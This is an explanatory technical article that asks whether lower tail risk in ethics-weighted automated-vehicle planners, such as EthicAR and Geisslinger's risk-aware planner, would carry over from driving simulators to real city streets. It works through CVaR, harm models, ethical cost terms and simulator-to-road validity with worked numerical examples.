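# Does lower tail risk in a driving simulator carry over to real city streets?

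## What is being asked, and what tail risk means

In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, with no human ready to take over. The software's planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, updating them as the scene changes. Many of these choices shift risk between people. For example, a car that squeezes past a cyclist saves its passengers a little time but raises the cyclist's chance of injury. Some researchers have therefore built ethics-weighted planners, which score each possible path partly by the risk to each road user, weighted by stated ethical principles. In simulators, these planners lower the risk that the car imposes on others, including in the most dangerous moments. That does not mean they would do the same in a real city, among people driving, cycling and walking.

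### A car behind a cyclist

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a car following a cyclist on a two-lane road while dense traffic fills the opposite lane. The car is the automated vehicle under test, usually called the ego vehicle. The cyclist is a vulnerable road user, a person without a vehicle body for protection.

Li and Okhrin ran several planners through this scene in simulation. One had learned only the ordinary goals of making progress, holding a sensible speed, driving smoothly and not crashing. It started 3.2 seconds from hitting the cyclist, assuming that neither changed course or speed. It steered aside until the two paths no longer crossed, then immediately tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap. Their ethics-weighted planner, EthicAR, stayed back. The highest risk it imposed on anyone was about 0.1, where 1 means a certain collision with the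 greatest possible harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) had used much the same situation in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* to illustrate a risk ceiling. Their planner rules out the overtaking path because it exceeds the ceiling and a safer path, behind the cyclists, is available.

In the simulation, Li and Okhrin assumed a reliable perception system, so the planner always had accurate information about where everybody was. They calculated the risk to the cyclist from the cyclist's actual future path, with some random noise added. With the same car on a real street, low sun may blind a camera, or the cyclist may swerve around a pothole. The driver behind may lose patience with a car that doesn't overtake, and pull out around both of them. Hanging back is probably still the better choice, but how much better depends on things that the simulation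 left out.

### What the simulator contains

Such a test exercises several parts of the vehicle. Sensors (cameras, radar, laser scanners) collect raw signals. Perception software turns these into a list of objects, while localization software works out the car's own position. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, planning picks a path, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. If perception places the cyclist half a metre too far to the right, even a good planner will choose a path based on the wrong position. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that some newer systems replace several of these stages with one learned network. These systems still depend on good input.

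Li and Okhrin tested planning and a simple form of control in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, it is further back a moment later than it would otherwise have been, and the planner has to respond to that new situation. Open-loop testing compares a planned path with a recording, so the plan has no effect on what happens next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared the two kinds of score across a range of planners and found that older open-loop scores had almost no correlation with closed-loop results.

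Closed-loop simulation can still leave out other road users' reactions. In log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Braking changes the ego vehicle's own speed and position, but the driver behind it does not respond.

The situations come from a scenario bank, a fixed collection of traffic situations on which developers train or test a planner. Li and Okhrin took theirs from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six American cities. They trained on 1,300 scenarios and tested on 75 held-out scenarios, which they had not used in training. In November 2025 they revised the study and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*.

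Engineers use simulators because road testing is slow and some tests would be dangerous. Serious crashes are so rare that establishing a fatality rate from road driving alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and staging dangerous encounters with real cyclists could injure them. Software also changes faster than test vehicles can cover that distance, and each change may require new evidence. In a simulator, engineers can repeat the same near miss a thousand times, in parallel, with two versions of the planner.

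Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term "reality gap" for the difference between the results of a simulated test and those of the same test on the road. They say a simulator that is gentler than real roads creates false confidence, because failures never appear, while one that is harsher or just odd creates false alarms. When a test compares two planners, an error that affects both equally may do no damage, but an error that favours one can decide the result, as when a simulator without impatient drivers favours the planner that hangs back.

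### Average risk and tail risk

Suppose engineers run the cyclist encounter 20 times with each of two planners, varying the traffic slightly. For each run, they record a loss equal to 100 times the highest risk the car imposed on the cyclist. These numbers are invented and sorted from smallest to largest.

- Planner A: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 11, 60
- Planner B: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9

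Both lists add up to 100, so both planners have an average loss of 5, and the average can't distinguish them. When the sorted lists are compared position by position, planner A is better in 18 of the 20 runs but terrible in one, so most people would rather be the cyclist in front of planner B.

Tail risk is the risk in the worst small share of cases, rather than the average. Two common measures of it, both from finance, are value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst 10% of cases, VaR is the smallest loss that at least 90% of cases do not exceed. With 20 runs, that is the 18th-smallest loss, which is 3 for planner A and 6 for planner B. CVaR is the average loss within the worst stated share of cases. The worst 10% of 20 runs is two runs, so CVaR is (11 + 60) / 2 = 35.5 for planner A and (7 + 9) / 2 = 8 for planner B.

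| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 5 | 5 |
| VaR, worst 10% | 3 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 35.5 | 8 |
| Largest loss | 60 | 9 |

VaR and CVaR rank the planners differently on safety. VaR doesn't measure how bad outcomes are beyond the cutoff. If planner A's 60 were 90, its VaR would stay at 3, but its CVaR would rise to 50.5. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, treat this as the central practical difference between the two measures. CVaR is the more natural choice for a planner meant to prevent rare and severe harm.

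Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that a robot that plans only for the worst case may find no acceptable path, which is a reason not to use the largest loss as the measure of risk. A car that rejected every path where a crash was conceivable would never move. CVaR lies between the average and the largest loss. It equals the average when the chosen share is 100%, and approaches the largest loss as the share shrinks towards zero.

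There is also a formula that doesn't require sorting. For a loss $X$ and a worst share $\beta$ (0.1 for the worst 10%),

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(X) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, X - z)\big] \right\}.$$

Here $z$ is a trial cutoff, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all cases. Try $z = 3$ for planner A. Only two losses exceed it, by 8 and by 57, so the average excess over 20 runs is 65/20 = 3.25. Divide by 0.1, add 3, and the result is 35.5, as before. Other cutoffs give the same value or a higher one. The advantage of this form is computational: software can minimise CVaR with standard optimisation methods, whereas VaR is much harder to minimise. (Authors differ on notation. Some label the worst 10% as level 0.1 and others as level 0.9.)

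When the chosen share of worst cases isn't a whole number of cases, calculating CVaR requires a rule for the fraction. For example, the worst 8% of 20 runs is 1.6 runs. Sarykalin and colleagues give the worst run full weight and the next one a weight of 0.6, which gives planner A a CVaR of about 41.6. Some planners instead round up to two whole runs, which gives 35.5. The two rules give noticeably different results when there are few runs.

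Some planners already use tail measures to choose their actions. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) presents a driving planner that scores each candidate path by its average predicted quality, then subtracts one penalty for the gap between that average and the CVaR of the worst predictions, and another for instability across predicted futures. (Higher quality is better, so the tail is the low end.) In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) use a tail measure for small mobile robots that have to pass through a bottleneck before a moving obstacle closes it. Their planner samples possible futures for each command and penalises the CVaR of the risk. It had no collisions in 60 simulated runs, while a version that scored average risk, with the same safety filter, had one. The difference is in the expected direction, but a single collision is very weak evidence.

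Claims about tails also rest on little data. Li and Okhrin observed that risk costs during training were close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, and the spikes are the part that matters for tail risk. The worst 5% of 75 held-out scenarios is fewer than four scenarios. Sarykalin and colleagues also warn that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data when the model of the tail (here, the simulator) is poor, because CVaR uses the extreme losses that VaR discards.

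### Three claims about a safer planner

Someone who reports that an ethics-weighted planner has lower tail risk could mean any of the following:

1. The gain holds on held-out scenarios from the same scenario bank.
2. The planner that is safer in the simulator is also safer on the road (transfer of direction).
3. The reduction on the road is about as large as in the simulator (transfer of size).

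Transfer of size implies transfer of direction. A gain on held-out scenarios implies neither.

The held-out claim can be tested entirely in a simulator. Testers run both planners on situations that neither has trained on, and check that the difference in tail risk is larger than chance would produce. A good result makes it unlikely that the planner merely memorised its training scenarios. But held-out scenarios share their cities, recording method and simulated physics with the training set, and a gain can fade before any road test. In Han and Zhu's own bottleneck tasks, imitations of two established planners collided in nearly every run. When Han and Zhu moved their robot planner to a public simulated benchmark, the two established planners reached the goal more reliably than it did. This reversal may be partly because the benchmark used the maintained versions of those planners, which may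 have been stronger, but the different test environment is an equally plausible cause.

Testing for transfer of direction requires measurements in both the simulator and the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot control, concludes from earlier work that paired simulated and real tests have to establish a simulator's usefulness, and that realistic images are no substitute. Researchers who study human drivers in simulators have long called this standard "relative validity". Fernandes, Macedo and Bandeira (2023), in *Beyond Basics*, explain it with an experiment in which drunk and sober people drive both a simulator and a real car. The simulator meets the standard if alcohol changes their driving in a similar way in both, even if speeds and lane positions differ between the two.

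The stricter standard, "absolute validity", requires the simulator's numbers to match those from the road. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, a study of older drivers, describes the evidence for it as limited. Absolute validity would be enough to show that the size of a reduction transfers, but it is slightly stricter than necessary. If a simulator understates the risk of both planners by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct, but the percentage reduction is not. For example, a fall from 10 to 6 in the simulator is a 40% reduction, while the matching fall from 20 to 16 on the road is 20%. A claim about size therefore has to specify whether the reduction is absolute or relative, and it needs evidence of the amount, not just the direction, in both the simulator and the street.

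*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared robot policies in a simulator and in the real world, from identical starting conditions. Simulated and real scores rose and fell together across four manipulation tasks, although the simulated scores were slightly too high. A policy that did much better than another in the simulator was therefore likely to do better in reality. A similar result for driving would help a city choose between two planners, but it would not be enough to estimate how many injuries the better planner would prevent.

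The usual statistics don't establish whether the size of a difference between planners carries over to real streets either. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports two of them, a correlation between simulated and real scores and a penalty for ranking policies in the wrong order. A simulator that halved every real score would do perfectly on both, even though it would also halve every difference between planners.

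These robot comparisons all concern success rates or average scores, and a rare event can change a tail more easily than an average. For example, suppose one in 20 of cautious planner B's street runs goes wrong because the driver behind swings out around the car and the cyclist, raising B's largest loss from 9 to 90. Even if the other 19 runs match the simulator's predictions exactly, B's CVaR rises from 8 to 48.5, above planner A's 35.5, and the ranking reverses. If such a run occurs only once in 200, a street trial of 20 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

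## How an ethics-weighted planner chooses a trajectory

Li and Okhrin took EthicAR's risk formulas from the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, so the older planner is the place to start. It repeats four steps at every time step:

1. Generate many candidate trajectories (a trajectory is a path plus the speed along it) and calculate the risk that each one poses to each road user.
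2. Sort the candidates into validity levels, partly by whether they exceed a ceiling on risk.
3. Calculate a cost for each candidate in the highest level that contains any.
4. Follow the cheapest candidate for one time step, then start again.

Ethical judgements enter through the measure of harm, the ceiling and the cost.

### Candidates and collision probabilities

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger's doctoral thesis (2024), describes a planner that measures position as distance along the route and sideways offset from it. To generate candidate trajectories, the planner picks several offsets and speeds for the end of the manoeuvre, fits a smooth curve to each, and combines the curves. Every candidate lasts two seconds, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h. Geisslinger also tried longer horizons, but they took more computation without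 significantly improving planning.

A neural network then predicts where the other road users will be at each tenth of a second. For each of them, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it (a two-dimensional normal distribution). The collision probability at time $t$ is roughly the part of that distribution that lies within the ego vehicle's outline:

$$p(t) \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f_t(x, y)\,dx\,dy$$

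Here $f_t$ is the predicted density, and the limits are the edges of the ego vehicle. Geisslinger adds similar distributions for the front and rear of the other vehicle, since its bumper can hit the ego vehicle even when its centre misses. This probability includes only uncertainty about other people's movements, not errors in the ego vehicle's own sensors and steering.

### Harm

A scraped door and a crushed pedestrian are both collisions, so the planner multiplies the probability by an estimate of harm. The estimate starts from the change in speed that a collision would force on road user A when A and B collide:

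$$v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2} \qquad\qquad \Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

The masses are $m$, the speeds are $v$, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root, $v_{\text{rel}}$, is their relative speed. Multiplying it by the fraction gives the change in A's velocity if the two move on together after the impact. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 5 m/s. The relative speed is 5 m/s, so the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s.

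A logistic curve turns the speed change into harm, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

$H$ is the estimated probability of an injury of level 3 ("serious") or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, the US road safety regulator's database of American crashes, with separate fits for people inside and outside a vehicle. The same speed change produces a higher $H$ for people outside a vehicle. For people inside one, $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact lands. In the raw data, a hit on the driver's side looks worse than one on the passenger's side because the passenger seat is more often empty, so the fit treats both sides alike. The model ignores property damage. It also ignores age, sex and other personal traits, as ethics committees have asked.

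Li and Okhrin used the coefficients $c_0 = 4.457$, $c_1 = 0.177$, and $c_{\text{area}} = 0.244$ for side impacts or −0.431 for rear impacts. With speeds in metres per second, a side impact has a harm of 0.08 at a speed change of 10, 0.34 at 20 and 0.75 at 30. They list no separate coefficients for pedestrians and cyclists.

The risk to person $i$ from trajectory $u$ is the highest product of probability and harm at any moment:

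$$R_i(u) = \max_t \; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

The planner doesn't add up the risks at each moment, because they come from the same possible collision. A car that would hit the cyclist after 1.2 seconds would usually still overlap the cyclist's predicted position at 1.3 seconds.

This risk is an expected value. A 1% chance of the greatest possible harm and a 10% chance of a tenth of that harm both give 0.01, though most people would worry more about the first. The calculation therefore discards some information about the tail before the planner compares any trajectories.

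### The ceiling

The planner sorts trajectories into four validity levels. From lowest to highest, these contain trajectories that the car can't physically drive, those that lead to a collision on the predicted paths, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner always chooses from the highest level that isn't empty. For valid trajectories, it minimises the total penalty for risk, comfort and mobility (roughly, progress towards the destination). If none is valid, it minimises the risk penalty alone.

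If every available trajectory exceeds the ceiling, the car will still take one of them. That is sensible, but it means that a stated ceiling of, say, 0.05 does not guarantee that nobody ever faces a risk above 0.05.

Geisslinger and colleagues give no value for the ceiling. They consider it a matter for public debate and offer the risk of human driving as a first indication. A simulator result therefore applies only to a planner with the ceiling and weights used in the test, and a city that changed either would be running an untested planner.

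### The four ethical terms

For a scene with $n$ road users, including those in the ego vehicle, the cost of risk combines four terms:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad\qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert$$

$$J_M = \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma} \qquad\qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The Bayes term, $J_B$, is the average risk, and minimising it is the utilitarian choice. The equality term, $J_E$, is the average difference in risk between two people.

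$J_M$, the maximin term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the worst-off. Risk is harm multiplied by a probability, which is usually small, so harms are usually much larger numbers than risks. An exponent $\gamma \geq 1$ shrinks them to a similar size. Ignoring probability can lead to odd choices. In one of Geisslinger's examples, two people either suffer certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5, or each have a 50% chance of a harm of 1. A planner using only the maximin term would choose the certain harms, although the gamble would lower the first person's expected harm to 0.5 and leave the second person's unchanged.

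The responsibility term, $J_R$, reduces the weight given to people who create the danger themselves. Each road user's share of responsibility, $r_i$, is at least 0 and below 1. The planner assigns it by working out the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. If a collision could happen only outside that area, for instance because a cyclist would have to run a red light, the cyclist bears some responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small share, since their mass and speed create most of the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues left this term out of their simulations because the other road users there didn't react to the ego vehicle.

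The combined equation in the preprint has a misprint. Its final term is $w_B J_B$, which would cancel the Bayes term. The surrounding text makes clear that this $J_B$ should be $J_R$, and the version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has the correct symbol.

Even the corrected equation has a flaw, because $J_B$ is an average while $J_R$ is a sum. With three road users, someone with $r_i = 0.5$ contributes $w_B(1/3 - 1/2)R_i$ to these two terms. That is negative, so the planner could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger's thesis fixes this by dividing $J_R$ by $n$, so the contribution becomes $w_B(1 - r_i)R_i/n$, which can't fall below zero.

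Geisslinger and colleagues average risk over people to keep the cost on the same scale in busy and quiet scenes. But averaging also makes one person's danger count for less against a quick trip when more people are nearby, which would matter most on city streets. Suppose a cyclist faces a risk of 0.10 and nobody else faces any. With two road users in the scene, the Bayes term is 0.05 and the equality term is 0.10. With ten, those terms fall to 0.01 and 0.02, but the comfort and mobility costs don't shrink with them.

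### Levelling risk

Suppose the ego vehicle can pass a cyclist closely, or pass wide and come nearer to an oncoming car. The risks below are for the ego vehicle's passenger, the oncoming driver and the cyclist, in that order. Assume both options have the same greatest possible harm, comfort and travel time.

| | Risks | Bayes | Equality | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.01, 0.01, 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
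| Wide pass | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

On the Bayes term alone, the planner passes closely. If the equality term has the same weight, it passes wide.

There is a good case that the wide pass is fairer. It halves the risk to the person in most danger, who gains nothing from the manoeuvre, and places part of the risk on the passenger, who gains some time. Geisslinger also cites a European Commission expert group that wants automated vehicles to correct inequalities between vulnerable and protected road users.

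The case against the manoeuvre is that two of the three people now face five times as much risk, and the oncoming driver, like the cyclist, had no say in it. Total expected harm also rises by a quarter, so if a fleet made this choice a million times, more people would be seriously hurt.

Reasonable people can disagree about the table, but the equality term also supports choices that are much harder to defend, because it measures only differences in risk. It can fall when safe people become less safe, even if nobody benefits. Suppose the close pass has risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, and the wide pass exposes all three people to 0.10. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.103 for the close pass and 0.100 for the wide pass. The planner therefore passes wide, which is worse for two people and better for none. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Geisslinger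 gives an extreme version, in which the equality term alone selects certain, maximal harm for two people over a small risk of minor harm to one of them. He concludes that a planner should combine several principles. The example here already combines two, so combining them helps only if the weights are right.

Geisslinger's own survey suggests a smaller weight for equality. He asked people to choose between pairs of outcomes for two strangers, then fitted weights to each person's answers. Across 247 participants, mostly young men and mostly from Germany, the average weights were 53.5% for the Bayes term, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. With these weights, the wide pass in the table still wins narrowly (0.0268 against 0.0284). In the example where it helps nobody, it now loses clearly (0.0535 against 0.0302).

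The equality term isn't needed to favour the wide pass in the table. A term equal to the highest individual risk would also favour it, with a value of 0.05 against 0.10 for the close pass, and would never reward making a safe person less safe. The planner has no such term. Its maximin term is similar but uses harm without probability.

### How EthicAR learns to limit risk

Geisslinger's planner calculates these costs while it drives. EthicAR uses them in training to shape a policy, a neural network that maps what the car observes to what it should do next. The network receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, along with the car's own state and route. It outputs a target speed, a target sideways position, and a time of up to two seconds to reach them. Conventional software then fits a smooth path and follows it. On the road,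 EthicAR does not score a list of candidate trajectories or check them against a ceiling.

The training cost at each time step is $3.33\,(J_B + J_E + J_M)$, so the three terms have equal weight and there is no responsibility term. Li and Okhrin kept the harm formula but replaced the collision probability with one that is quicker to compute:

$$P = \begin{cases} e^{-D^2/2} & \text{if the two vehicles' outlines overlap} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

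The outlines are rectangles around the ego vehicle's planned position and the other road user's most likely position. $D$ is the distance between those positions, measured in standard deviations of the prediction (the Mahalanobis distance). Li and Okhrin write the exponential in an equivalent form, as the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

$P$ measures closeness more than the true probability of collision. If the positions are half a metre apart and the standard deviation is 0.25 metres, $D = 2$ and $P = 0.14$, although two cars whose positions were predicted that precisely would almost certainly hit each other. At the same distance, a standard deviation of 1 metre raises $P$ to 0.88. A cyclist whose outline stays just clear of the car's has a $P$ of 0, no matter how uncertain the prediction is.

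During training, the policy also earns a reward for progress, a suitable speed and smooth driving. It gains 25 points for arriving, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Li and Okhrin then ask for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ whose expected cumulative cost stays within a limit $\eta$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \leq \eta$$

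$C_t$ is the ethical cost at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later costs count slightly less. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the exponent in the maximin term, and $D(\pi)$ is unrelated to the distance $D$. Li and Okhrin trained versions with limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0.

To enforce the limit, they use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, which works as a price on risk:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\big]$$

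While the expected cost is above the limit, training raises $\lambda$, which increases the penalty for risky behaviour. Once the cost is below the limit, training lowers $\lambda$, and progress can have more influence on the policy. Unlike with a fixed penalty, nobody has to guess in advance how much reward a unit of risk is worth.

Dangerous moments are rare in the training data, so the policy could easily learn little from them. Training methods of this type store past moments and replay them, normally at random. EthicAR gives each stored moment a priority, based on how badly the network predicted its consequences:

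$$\text{priority} = \omega_r \lvert\delta_r\rvert + \omega_c \lvert\delta_c\rvert$$

Each moment's replay priority is a weighted sum of its prediction errors for reward, $\delta_r$, and cost, $\delta_c$. The larger error gets more weight, up to five times as much as the smaller one. Suppose an ordinary moment and a near miss both have a reward error of 1, but the cost error is 0.05 for the ordinary moment and 5 for the near miss. Their priorities are about 0.84 and 4.3, so training can replay the near miss about five times as often.

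Frequent replay would exaggerate how common near misses are, so each replayed moment also receives a correction that shrinks as its replay probability grows. By the end of training, the correction should cancel the exaggeration. Replay therefore helps the policy learn from rare, high-risk moments, but the goal is still an average that gives them no extra weight.

### Why a limit on expected cost doesn't limit the tail

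Planners A and B in the cyclist example had the same average loss but very different tails. EthicAR's limit applies to the average cost, so it also allows policies with the same average to have very different tails. For example, a policy with a cumulative cost of 0 on 19 drives and 10 on the twentieth averages 0.5, which satisfies even the strictest limit of 0.6, but its CVaR for the worst 5% of drives is 10.

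Because costs can't be negative, a limit on the average also limits the tail. If the average is at most 0.6, the worst 5% of drives can average at most 0.6/0.05 = 12, but that is 20 times the stated limit and gives very little protection. CVaR is never below the average, so a CVaR of at most 0.6 guarantees an average of at most 0.6.

Li and Okhrin's worst-case results suggest that EthicAR does lower tail risk in practice, but its training doesn't require it to. If the mix of ordinary and dangerous situations changed, the policy could keep its average within the limit while its worst cases got much worse.

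### Planners that use CVaR directly

Several planners from 2025 and 2026 include tail risk when they choose a trajectory. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates ten possible futures for the surrounding traffic and looks for one trajectory that works in all of them. It measures how far the car falls short of a minimum safe distance in each future, and penalises the average shortfall in the worst tenth of futures, at ten moments over the next five seconds. A common alternative, the chance constraint, limits only the share of futures with a shortfall, so it treats missing the safe distance by 10 centimetres the same as missing it by 5 metres.

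With ten futures, however, the worst tenth is a single future, so the CVaR in these tests is just the largest shortfall in the sample. With 200 futures, it would be an average over 20 and much less sensitive to one strange prediction. *RiSE-Drive* has a similarly small tail. For each of 64 candidates, it estimates ten points on the distribution of outcomes and averages the lowest two.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses CVaR as a limit instead of a penalty. An ordinary controller proposes steering and acceleration, and a safety filter changes them as little as it can. The filter requires $\dot h + \kappa h \geq 0$, where $h$ is the distance between the car and a pedestrian beyond a required minimum, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The car must therefore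 close in more slowly as $h$ shrinks. Since both positions are uncertain, the filter checks many sampled pairs of positions and keeps the CVaR of the violations below a small allowance.

Running the CVaR filter all the time would be slow and make the car overcautious. Chang and colleagues therefore use a simpler filter by default and switch to the CVaR filter when too many recent time steps have fallen short of a safety margin. How often the CVaR filter runs thus depends on the traffic and sensor noise the car encounters, and a simulator may model both inaccurately.

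None of these planners is ethics-weighted. Their losses are distances or general driving scores, and a missing half metre counts the same beside a lorry as beside a cyclist. Combining the two approaches is easy on paper. In EthicAR's constraint, one could replace the expected cumulative cost with its CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big) \leq \eta$$

This would limit the average ethical cost of the worst 5% of drives. Training would probably be harder, because only one drive in 20 would show whether the policy was meeting the limit.

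Even then, the tail would consist of simulated drives. The planners above have a similar problem, since they take CVaR over predicted futures. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, point out that such a number describes the prediction and doesn't certify what will happen. To correct for this, they use conformal calibration, which involves running a fixed planner on recorded drives and measuring how far the predicted clearance exceeded the clearance that the chosen trajectory would really have had. With 99 drives and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, they would take the 90th smallest of these errors and subtract it from every later prediction. On recordings from the nuPlan driving dataset, with the same planner throughout, the correction was 1.43 metres when they predicted clearance from a single future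 and 0.03 metres when they used the CVaR of clearance over sampled futures.

After the correction, the stated clearance holds on at least 90% of new drives, even if the prediction model is poor. This guarantee requires the new drives to come from the same population as the recorded ones, so a correction calibrated in one city isn't guaranteed to work in another, or in the same city once other drivers have learned how the car behaves.

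## Reading the simulator results

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The scenarios cover city streets, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. As in log replay, the other road users don't react to the ego vehicle.

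The test compared three planners. The ethical planner accounted for everyone's risk, with equal weights on its ethical principles. The selfish planner minimised only the ego vehicle's risk, and the standard planner did not account for risk.

### Risk and harm in 2,000 scenarios

Most risk values were close to zero for all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest separately for the ego vehicle, for third parties (everyone outside it), and for the vulnerable road users among the third parties. The ethical and selfish planners had lower values than the standard planner in every group. The ego vehicle faced similar risks with the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner imposed clearly lower risks on third parties than the selfish planner did, especially on vulnerable road users.

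Geisslinger's team present these values in charts and put the raw results in a separate data file, so their text gives a ranking but no percentages. They also don't say whether each scenario contributed one value. If each did, the 100 highest of the 2,000 values are exactly the worst 5%, and their average is the CVaR. If one long near miss could contribute a value at every time step, the 100 highest may come from far fewer than 100 incidents.

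Geisslinger and colleagues also added up the harm from the simulated collisions. Third parties as a whole fared about equally with the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the mismatch with the risk values to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but collision harm is closer than risk scores to what a city cares about.

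Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, ran the original planner on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios alongside their own variant, which has an extra utilitarian cost and a different prediction network. They do print the harm totals:

| | Original planner | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
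| Harm to the ego vehicle's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to third parties | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Part of that borne by vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

The variant reduced total harm by 19%, but harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11%. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on their utilitarian term may have caused this rise, but it could also be due to chance. Harm to one person can be as high as 1, so a single badly injured cyclist would be enough to produce the whole increase of 0.34.

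The original planner failed to complete 29% of the scenarios, and Wei and Wang don't break those failures down. If some runs ended early without a crash, the simulator never tested the planner on the rest of those scenarios.

### EthicAR on 75 held-out scenarios

Li and Okhrin trained and tested EthicAR in MetaDrive, a simulator that can rebuild recorded traffic scenes. Each planner trained for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of simulated driving. The ethical mode used the cost function described earlier, while the selfish mode counted only the ego vehicle's risk. The standard mode was a simpler learning planner with no risk cost at all. These are the average risks on the 75 held-out scenarios, from the August 2025 version of the study:

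| Mode | Cost limit | Risk to others | Risk to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.025 ± 0.011 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.044 ± 0.023 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 ± 0.076 | 0.031 ± 0.012 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.031 ± 0.017 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

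With the strictest limit, the ethical mode imposed 82% less risk on others than the standard mode. But the selfish mode, which gave other people's risk no weight, imposed 75% less, so about nine-tenths of the improvement didn't require giving their risk any weight. Li and Okhrin attribute this to smoother, safer paths for the ego vehicle, which also make things safer for the people around it. This makes sense, since any collision with the ego vehicle involves both parties.

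The ethical cost adds the remaining reduction from 0.099 to 0.071, but this effect is much less certain. The same limit isn't equally strict in both modes, because it applies to different costs. The ethical mode with a limit of 1.0 imposed the same average risk on others as the selfish mode with a limit of 0.6. Li and Okhrin write that tightening the limit reduces risk in both modes, but in the selfish mode the risk to others first rose from 0.119 to 0.157. If results can move by 0.04 in the wrong direction, the 0.03 difference between modes could easily be due to chance variation in training.

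Li and Okhrin also trained two reduced versions of EthicAR, one without prioritised replay and one without a memory of earlier observations. In five of six comparisons, these versions imposed more risk on others in ethical mode than in selfish mode. Li and Okhrin see this as a sign that the reduced versions didn't learn properly. They may well be right, but the benefit of the ethical cost still appeared consistently in only one of the three designs.

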